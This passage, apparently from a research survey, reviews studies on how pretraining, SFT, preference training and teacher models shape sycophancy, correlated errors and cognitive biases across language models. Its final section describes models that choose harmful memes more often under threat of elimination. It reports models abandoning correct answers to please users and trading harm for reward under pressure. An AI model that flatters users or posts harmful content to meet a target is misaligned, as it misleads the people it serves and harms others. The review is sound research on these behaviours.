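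How much people prefer agreeable responses also varies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in three preference datasets, then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How strongly the preferences that developers collect favor flattery therefore depends on whom they ask and what they ask them to judge.

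### How preference training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when a bias in people's choices makes a model more sycophantic, which it doesn't always do. When a user's prompt states a false belief, the model starts with some probability of giving each possible response. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies each of these probabilities by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for the response, and β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.)

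Suppose that the starting model agrees with the false belief with probability p. Write m₁ for the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ for the average over the responses that don't agree. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, that is, when agreement and the weight e^(r/β) have a positive covariance across the starting model's responses. If p is 0.2, m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1, the probability of agreement rises from 20% to about 33%. If p is zero, the probability of agreement stays at zero whatever the reward, because the weights only rescale the probabilities of responses the starting model could already give.

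When the penalty is strong, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues traced this reward gap to people's choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the reward model can fit those choices perfectly, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. That average can be negative even when people choose agreement most of the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are negative because the tenth pair outweighs the other nine.

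To test how often public reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending partly on how the model behaved before.

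### Three open pipelines

Stage tracing, which located much of the narrowing of chatbots' answers in post-training, can also show how sycophantic models are before preference optimization. Yang and colleagues applied it to SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then challenges the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one.
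- The opinion test is the one from Perez and colleagues. A score of 50% is neutral, because the model would side with the user as often as against.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful assumptions.

The scores in the table are percentages. The final checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

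| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
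| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore trace most sycophancy to earlier stages.

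The 92% figure understates how much preference optimization sometimes contributed. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 72.1% to 84.8% during SFT and then to 92.0% during preference optimization, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. The largest late increase came from RLVR, which raised OLMo 3's opinion score by 11.7 points even though it rewards checkable answers rather than agreeable ones.

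The benchmarks also give opposite results for the base models, which score lowest on ELEPHANT and highest on SycEval. Part of the SycEval result may come from weak or unstable answers. The researchers had to filter out incoherent base-model responses, and SmolLM3's score fell to 24.5% after midtraining, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the midtraining score, but comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would suggest that post-training made SmolLM3 less sycophantic.

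Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they found an internal direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers and measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

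This evidence is only suggestive, partly because preference optimization trains on the difference between two responses, and averaging over the data can hide that difference. Chosen responses did activate the direction more than rejected ones in all three families. The direction may also reflect a friendly tone, since high-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun".

Shared training practice contributes to sycophancy even if preference optimization mostly doesn't, because developers also choose their SFT data. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from other companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training, so human preferences could enter a new model through distillation before its own preference optimization begins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and can't rule it out, because the makers of those chatbots keep their recipes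 private. ELEPHANT gives the clearest evidence for SFT as a cause, with increases of 27 to 35 points at that stage in all three lineages.

### The choice of teacher models

Of the three models, only OLMo 3 had scores that rose on every benchmark during preference optimization. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger rise and identifies a likely cause. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO).

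In about half of the DPO data, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favored the smaller model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

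They then trained 15 models using different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. Larger teachers are usually more sycophantic, so the effect may partly reflect other differences related to size. The results still show that developers can change this behavior greatly without changing the base model or the SFT data.

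The training pairs look harmless. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and the researchers found no case of a model giving in to a mistaken objection. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

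Human raters' preference for flattery can't directly explain this increase, because the developers always marked the larger model's response as the preferred one. The formula from Shapira and colleagues can still describe the increase if the reward model's score is replaced with the reward that DPO learns implicitly. The bias in that reward would come from the teachers.

Tülu 3's tendency to give way fell slightly during DPO, for which its developers had used an AI judge to choose responses from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the tendency more than doubled. Yang and colleagues likewise found that Tülu 3's SycEval score fell during preference optimization, while OLMo 3's rose. The same training stage can therefore have opposite effects in two recipes from the same institute.

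If stronger models generally give in to users more often, many developers could make their models sycophantic in the same way just by training on the best available responses, which tend to come from larger models. The GPT-judged half of OLMo 3's preference data is consistent with this. It drew on 23 models and still raised the sycophancy rate, though by less than half as much as the full dataset did.

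### Gap, push and flip

Most of these studies count how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes the influence of the user's claim with the strength of the model's original preference. They separated the two by using multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly.

Take a question that the model answers correctly, and suppose the user suggests a particular wrong option.

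- The gap is log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested option), measured before the suggestion. It is the lead that the model's own answer has.
- The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead.
- A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose that "I think the answer is B" has a push of 1.5 on two models that both prefer C:

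| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a small lead | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Flips to B |
| Model with a large lead | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Stays with C |

Before the suggestion, C is about 2.7 times as likely as B in one model and 20 times as likely in the other. The suggestion divides both ratios by about 4.5, so it influences the two models equally. But B becomes the more likely answer only in the first model, so a flip rate would make that model look sycophantic and the other look robust.

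Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints in five lineages on four sets of questions and found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on most sets. When a user's suggestion came before the question, post-trained models flipped their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct, so a low flip rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

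The researchers divided each model's correctly answered questions into five groups by the size of the gap, so they could compare two models fairly on questions where their gaps were similar.

### Claims in the prompt

The researchers first placed a single sentence suggesting an answer before each question, and varied who made the suggestion and how forcefully. Every base model moved toward the suggested answer. A professor's statement had more influence than one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and the user's insistence had more influence than the professor's statement.

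Post-training mostly kept this ranking. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sentences and checked whether each went the same way in a base model and in the released model trained from it. Across five lineages and four question sets, 196 of the 200 comparisons matched. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

The deference in base models is modest, however. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", makes the model more likely to choose it. Depending on the model, a mention alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Beyond that, the professor's statement or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds in base models, and the unreliable stranger's statement added almost nothing. Post-training raised the added effect of the professor and the user to between two and four units in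 OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in models built on Llama 3.1. Developers' recipes therefore affect how much a speaker's claim influences the model, even though the ranking of speakers already exists in base models.

The task explanation fits this ranking well. In human writing, an answer is more likely to appear after someone has endorsed it, especially someone who knows the subject, so a model that ignored endorsements would predict text less accurately. Following an endorsement isn't always a fault, since a professor's opinion is often good evidence. But the five lineages contain only four base models, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, and all four learned largely from the modern web. That shared training data could explain the ranking equally well.

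### Objections in conversation

Yao and colleagues also let the model answer first, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no argument and names no other answer. The base models for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 mostly kept their answers. They dropped at most 20% of their answers in every group of questions except the two where Qwen2.5's lead was smallest. Where their leads were largest, they dropped almost none. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, so the researchers couldn't measure how often it kept its answers.

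Every post-trained checkpoint whose base model could be measured dropped its answers more often than that base model did at similar leads. The released models dropped more than half of the answers with the smallest leads and 6% to 52% of those with the largest. This behavior was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, post-trained models switched answers on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on every question in its largest-lead group at every post-training stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would switch less often when its lead was larger. Qwen2.5 Instruct did switch less often on those questions,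 changing its answer on nearly all of its small-lead questions but about a quarter of its large-lead ones.

Base models may keep their answers because they tend to repeat what is already in the text. They also have little experience of playing an assistant whose user objects. This would make their apparent resistance less impressive, but the tendency to give way would still arise in post-training. The Llama 3.1 base model is harder to explain, because it switched to a named alternative about half the time regardless of its lead. The contrast between base and post-trained models is therefore clearest for objections that name no answer.

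The evidence therefore supports treating sycophancy as at least two behaviors with different origins. In pretraining, models acquire some deference to claims in a prompt, which the prediction task or the shared corpus can explain. Post-training then teaches them to give way to an objection that comes with no argument. Shared training practice is the stronger explanation for this second behavior, particularly because the extent to which models give way varies so much between recipes. It is less clear why every recipe tested produces some of it. One possibility is that users in instruction data are usually right when they ask for a correction, so models learn to comply.

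### Whether two behaviors explain the earlier results

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed largely because they measured different behaviors. This explains some of the disagreement. Perez and colleagues put an opinion in the prompt and found that base models' answers agreed with it, while Blank and colleagues challenged models' answers in conversation and found that post-training had an effect.

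In a harder test, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put misleading cues in the prompts of five base models and their post-trained versions (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*). The seven kinds of cue included a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers. Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues, though they should have done so often if base models already defer to claims in a prompt. The Llama 3.1 base model switched from a correct answer to the cue's answer 11 times, and the post-trained version did so about 5,950 times. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

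Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies agree once flips are separated from pushes. That can't fully explain the difference, because post-training produces larger leads, which should make flips rarer, yet Gupta and colleagues found far more of them. Only one of the seven cues was a direct suggestion from the user, which may explain some of the difference. That cue was also the only one that left a clear trace in the base models' internal states. Both studies therefore find that base models register a user's suggestion, but they differ on how often it changes the answer.

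Qwen2.5 is the exception in both studies. Its base model followed Gupta and colleagues' cues more often than its post-trained version did, and gave way to bare objections more often than the other base models when its lead was small. Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but couldn't test it. If it is the cause, shared training practice can make even a base model sycophantic.

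The table compares the main results with the two-behavior account:

| Result | Test | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues found agreement in large base models | Opinion in the prompt | Yes |
| nostalgebraist found little in OpenAI's base models | Opinion in the prompt | No |
| Gupta and colleagues found that most base models rarely follow cues | Cues in the prompt | Only partly |
| Blank and colleagues found a large rise during OLMo 3's DPO | Objection in conversation | Yes |
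| Yang and colleagues found the highest SycEval scores in base models | Rebuttals in conversation | No |
| Genadi and colleagues found that small base models abandon about half their answers | Bare objection in conversation | No |

The SycEval result may be less of a problem than it looks, because its later rebuttals include justifications and citations, which give a model some reason to reconsider, and because base models have smaller leads to overcome. The result from Genadi and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite, is harder to explain because the challenge came with no supporting argument. But those models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, versus 7 to 8 billion in Yao and colleagues' main experiments. Studies also differ in how they get a base model to hold a conversation.

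Nostalgebraist and Perez and colleagues used the same kind of test, so a distinction between two behaviors can't settle the original dispute. Yang and colleagues found scores of 71% to 72% in three newer base models, which supports Perez and colleagues, but chatbot text may have influenced those models during pretraining. Chatbot text is unlikely to explain the agreement with users that Perez and colleagues found, because their models predated ChatGPT. Differences in the training text or the prompts are more plausible causes. OpenAI's base models were also trained to predict human text but barely favored the user's opinion, so the prediction task doesn't seem to make such agreement inevitable.

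## Shared errors and shared cognitive biases

Different language models also make the same mistakes when no user is pushing them toward a mistake. Some are wrong answers to exam questions, and others are cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people.

### Why shared mistakes are more informative

Two good models will both say that Paris is the capital of France because that is the correct answer, and we learn almost nothing from their agreement about how developers trained them. But a question usually has several wrong answers, so when two models give the same one, something other than the truth must have led them to it.

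Accurate models also agree a lot by chance. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the agreement between two models with what independent errors would produce. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, and a third of those joint errors match by luck. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.813. If the models actually agree on 87% of questions, their similarity is

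(0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.30

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than just its top choice.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which this baseline ignores. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and two people who have never met may fall for the same one. Answer keys can also be wrong, which makes two models that both know the right answer appear to share a mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such faulty keys in MMLU-Pro, a test that Goel and colleagues use. The letters that label the options can also affect errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill,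 was a preference for certain answer letters, although this result depended on one small model.

### Errors across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
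|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual agreement when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Extra agreement if from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if built on the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |

A shared company or architecture explains little of the excess agreement. On the Hugging Face data, the regression behind these figures still predicts about 40% agreement for two models of average accuracy that share neither. Some companies may have undisclosed ties, though. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

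More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two average models and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. The task explanation predicts this trend, but faulty answer keys could also produce it, because they account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. The models were only slightly more alike on the questions that the fewest of them answered correctly. Faulty keys should be concentrated in those questions, so they probably aren't the main cause of the trend.

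The same paper has evidence for the practice explanation. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. The base version of Falcon3, a transformer, had a similarity score of 0.042 with Llama 3.1 and 0.024 with Mistral, while the instruction-tuned versions scored 0.173 and 0.158. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers used similar instruction datasets. But greater confidence may explain some of the increase, because the score uses probabilities and post-training tends to raise the probability of a model's top answer.

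Architecture seems to matter less. Among the base models, a Falcon3 model with the Mamba architecture was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer (0.062) than to Llama or Mistral (0.017 and 0.011).

### Forecasting errors

In May 2026, Spiro reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that models from three developers make highly correlated forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all since settled. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. They barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

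Spiro lists three possible causes (overlapping web text, similar effects of RLHF and the common transformer design) and doesn't try to separate them. A more basic problem is that these correlations would be high even for models with little in common, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, every model that gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction.

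The size of this effect is easy to work out for an idealized pair of forecasters. Suppose that both are well calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and that their forecasts are independent once the outcome is fixed. The correlation between their errors is then

average squared error / variance of the outcomes

If half of the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. The three models had average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18. Two idealized forecasters with an error of 0.18 would have a correlation of 0.72, almost as high as the lowest that Spiro found. The real models weren't perfectly calibrated, so this is only a rough guide. Still, most of the correlation could come from the outcomes. Spiro compares the models' correlations with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 publication, so it can't be based on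 Metaculus, which didn't exist until 2015.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared fault. Spiro suspects that models inherited their biases from people, because the human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release followed a similar pattern across topics. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five topics.

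*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) also attributes shared errors to pretraining without testing that explanation. In the study, 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and agreed with one another more than with expert raters. But the experts watched videos of the lessons, while the models all read the same transcripts. When Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much the students learned, the choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error. Some of the rest comes from the lessons themselves and from noise in measuring learning, so it can't all be attributed to pretraining.

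One misunderstanding can sometimes account for much of the similarity between models' errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models estimated the coefficients of statistical regressions, and Claude's errors correlated with theirs at 0.96 and 0.97. A regression coefficient describes the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. The models' errors partly followed the difference between this effect and the simple association between two variables, as a person's errors would if they confused the two quantities. When the researchers removed that component, the correlations fell on the real datasets but not in a randomized test.

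### Four models on 300 writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (June 2026), Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. Each model was right 74% to 82% of the time, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. Fukui argues that the shared errors must come from the web text all four models learned from, because their developers and designs differ.

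On a yes-or-no question, models that are wrong necessarily agree. If the four models had made independent errors at their actual rates, they would all have been wrong on only about five questions. But questions differ in difficulty. If the models all knew the same 60% of the answers and each guessed the rest by tossing a coin, they would still be right 80% of the time, and all four would be wrong on about 75 questions without sharing any false belief. The actual count is more than twice that, so differences in difficulty probably don't fully explain it.

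However, the answer key is doubtful. In 75 of the 172 cases, the models classified a script as used for religion and the key classified it as not. Fukui acknowledges that scholars could reasonably disagree about some of these, including the Mongolian and Manchu scripts, in which people copied Buddhist texts. Other entries look wrong. The key lists Arabic and hiragana as having no diacritics, but Arabic can mark short vowels above and below its letters, and hiragana marks voiced consonants with small strokes. An AI model also helped code the database.

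Fukui reports that the models' error patterns correlate at 0.85 to 0.98, higher than in the forecasting study. These correlations compare error rates across only ten types of question, so they mostly show that the models find the same types hard, or disagree with the answer key about the same ones. Across the 300 scripts, the models' accuracy correlates at 0.37 to 0.58.

Shared web text remains a plausible cause. Much of the online text about a little-known script comes from outsiders, and a model could learn their stereotypes. But all four models are assistants, so they also share post-training practices. Most of the joint errors were a wrong "yes", which could reflect a tendency to agree with what the question suggests. Even without the religion question, wrong "yes" answers outnumbered wrong "no" answers by 1.77 to 1. Testing the base models would have helped to distinguish errors learned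 from the web from a tendency to agree learned in post-training.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) test whether language models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or from the data used in fine-tuning. They fine-tune each of several base models on each of several instruction datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. Models with the same base should have similar biases whatever the dataset if the biases come from pretraining, while models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the data creates them.

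Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the official fine-tuned versions had opposite biases in some tests. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models.

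They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to two versions of a prompt. In the test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, the model plays a manager deciding how much testing equipment to allocate to a project. One version asks only for a percentage. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a model that moves from 50% to 60% scores about 0.17. A negative score means the model moved away from the anchor.

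The average scores across the three seeds show that different biases follow different parts of training:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (swayed by how a choice is worded) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity (giving bad news too much weight) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
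| In-group (favoring one's own group) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Framing and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model. Negativity bias follows the instruction data, and in-group bias follows neither consistently.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers, called its bias vector, and measured how well the vectors formed groups. For one model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

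s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score of a grouping is the average of s over all models. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The researchers also repeated the analysis with about 6,000 scores, one for each scenario used to test a bias.

| Grouped by | 32 bias scores | Scenario scores | Scenario scores, Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
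| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The last column shows a replication with six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations. In every column, grouping the models by base model works best. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data only adjusts them.

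### How much the clusters show

The base model consistently had a larger effect than the instruction data, but models grouped only weakly by either. On the 32 bias scores, the average distance was 1.18 between two models with the same base and 1.33 between two with different bases. It was 1.24 between models with the same instruction data and 1.28 between models with different instruction data. On the scenario scores, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, about half as strong as the base model's by silhouette score.

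Random variation probably weakened both groupings. When only the random seed changed, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Three seeds are too few to average out variation that large.

Base models also differ in more than their training text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, and T5 was trained to fill gaps in text rather than to predict the next token. Any of these differences could produce different biases. Llama 2 and Mistral are much closer in size and design, which makes the replication useful, but it covers only six models. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten. The same outside group also fine-tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so its training methods could explain some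 of the similarity that the analysis attributes to the base model.

The main experiment probably understates the effect of the instruction data because the fine-tuning was light. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85% of the official versions' gains on a knowledge test, but their average bias scores correlated with the official versions' at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The official Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the lightly trained version averaged 0.19 for both, so more thorough training on Flan seems to have produced much stronger biases.

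It is also unclear what pretraining contributes. Itzhak and colleagues report base-model scores for two kinds of bias, and both models scored close to zero on each. After fine-tuning, the official OLMo scored 0.53 on belief bias for invalid arguments, and Flan-T5 scored 0.39. On these scores alone, the biases appear to come from fine-tuning, but Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. The popular metaphors followed a similar pattern, but in that case researchers could find the favorites in the base models' probabilities.

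Gupta and colleagues' findings on misleading cues give a reason to doubt that every bias in a finished model was already present in its base model, although those cues aren't the same as the 32 biases. In four of the five families, once the researchers controlled for the questions, the base model's internal states barely distinguished the prompts that fooled the post-trained version from those that didn't. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts earlier findings that some biases of early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and that instruction tuning gave other models biases their base versions lacked.

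Even a perfect version of this experiment would explain only why models' biases differ, not why all models have some of the same ones.

### The missing preference stage

Cross-tuning used only supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't detect biases that models learn from human preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that annotators' cognitive biases can pass through the reward model into the language model. If rival developers share annotators, their models could acquire the same biases even if their base models differ.

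In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) crossed base models with different kinds of preference training, but they measured political and social opinions rather than cognitive biases. They trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 base models on survey questions for which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied the share of answers from each group from 0% to 100%. Every model started with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both in either order.

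The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from one group, a model might side with that group 90% of the time. The sequence of training methods affected this exaggeration more than the base model did. Models whose training ended in GRPO exaggerated least, and those whose training ended in DPO were among the worst. Models from different developers could therefore end up with similarly exaggerated opinions if the developers use the same sequence and their data leans the same way.

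Depending on the data mixture, SFT produced versions of Llama 3.1 that sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. This is consistent with the cross-tuning result, because Liu and colleagues trained directly on the opinions they tested, while Tulu-2 and Flan are general collections not designed to teach anchoring or framing. Base models may determine many biases simply because ordinary instruction data rarely addresses them.

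The opinions also spread through distillation. Liu and colleagues used their Llama 3.1 models as teachers for smaller Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models, with training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. The students still picked up their teachers' preferences.

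## Misaligned behavior found in several developers' models

Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving people, cheating on a task or doing harm to reach a target. Sycophancy is a mild case. Finding the same misbehavior in every model tested is not enough to infer that any language model would behave that way. Sakib, Haque and colleagues made an inference of this kind in *MemeEconomy* (November 2026), based on a simulated market in internet memes.

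### Ten models in a meme market

In each round, a model reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event that went viral. It then picks one of several memes about the event and a community to post it in, and the post earns points called karma. Some memes are harmful, meaning they contain slurs, mock a disability or religion, present invented claims as fact or advocate violence. The prompt includes a warning that moderators may remove them. In the high-pressure version, the model must also reach 50,000 karma or be eliminated from the simulation, and the prompt adds a history of losses and some blame.

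All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure. The increase averaged 14.8 percentage points and ranged from 6.9 for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The harmful memes also had a lower expected value than harmless ones. If b is a meme's base score, a harmful meme posted in the right community earned 6b if it stayed up and lost 4b if moderators removed it, which happened 30% of the time. Its expected value was therefore 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b, while a harmless joke with the same base score earned 6b.

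Sakib and colleagues varied each part of the pressure separately for three of the models. Telling the models to maximize karma aggressively, threatening them or doubling the target had no clear effect. Adding the elimination rule, even in calm language, raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

Because the increase appeared across designs and developers, they call it a general response of alignment-trained models to economic stress, rather than one specific to a single training pipeline.

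### How much evidence ten models provide

Their statistical support is a sign test. If pressure had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of all ten moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

This calculation treats the ten models as independent coin tosses, but models from one developer usually share data and methods. Four of the models came from Google, three from Alibaba, two from Mistral and one from OpenAI. Counting developers instead of models gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which isn't unusually low.

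Even four may be too many, because developers copy one another. Suppose that the responses of any two models have a correlation of ρ. If one model's response has variance σ², the average of n responses has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), compared with σ²/n for independent models. The n models therefore provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

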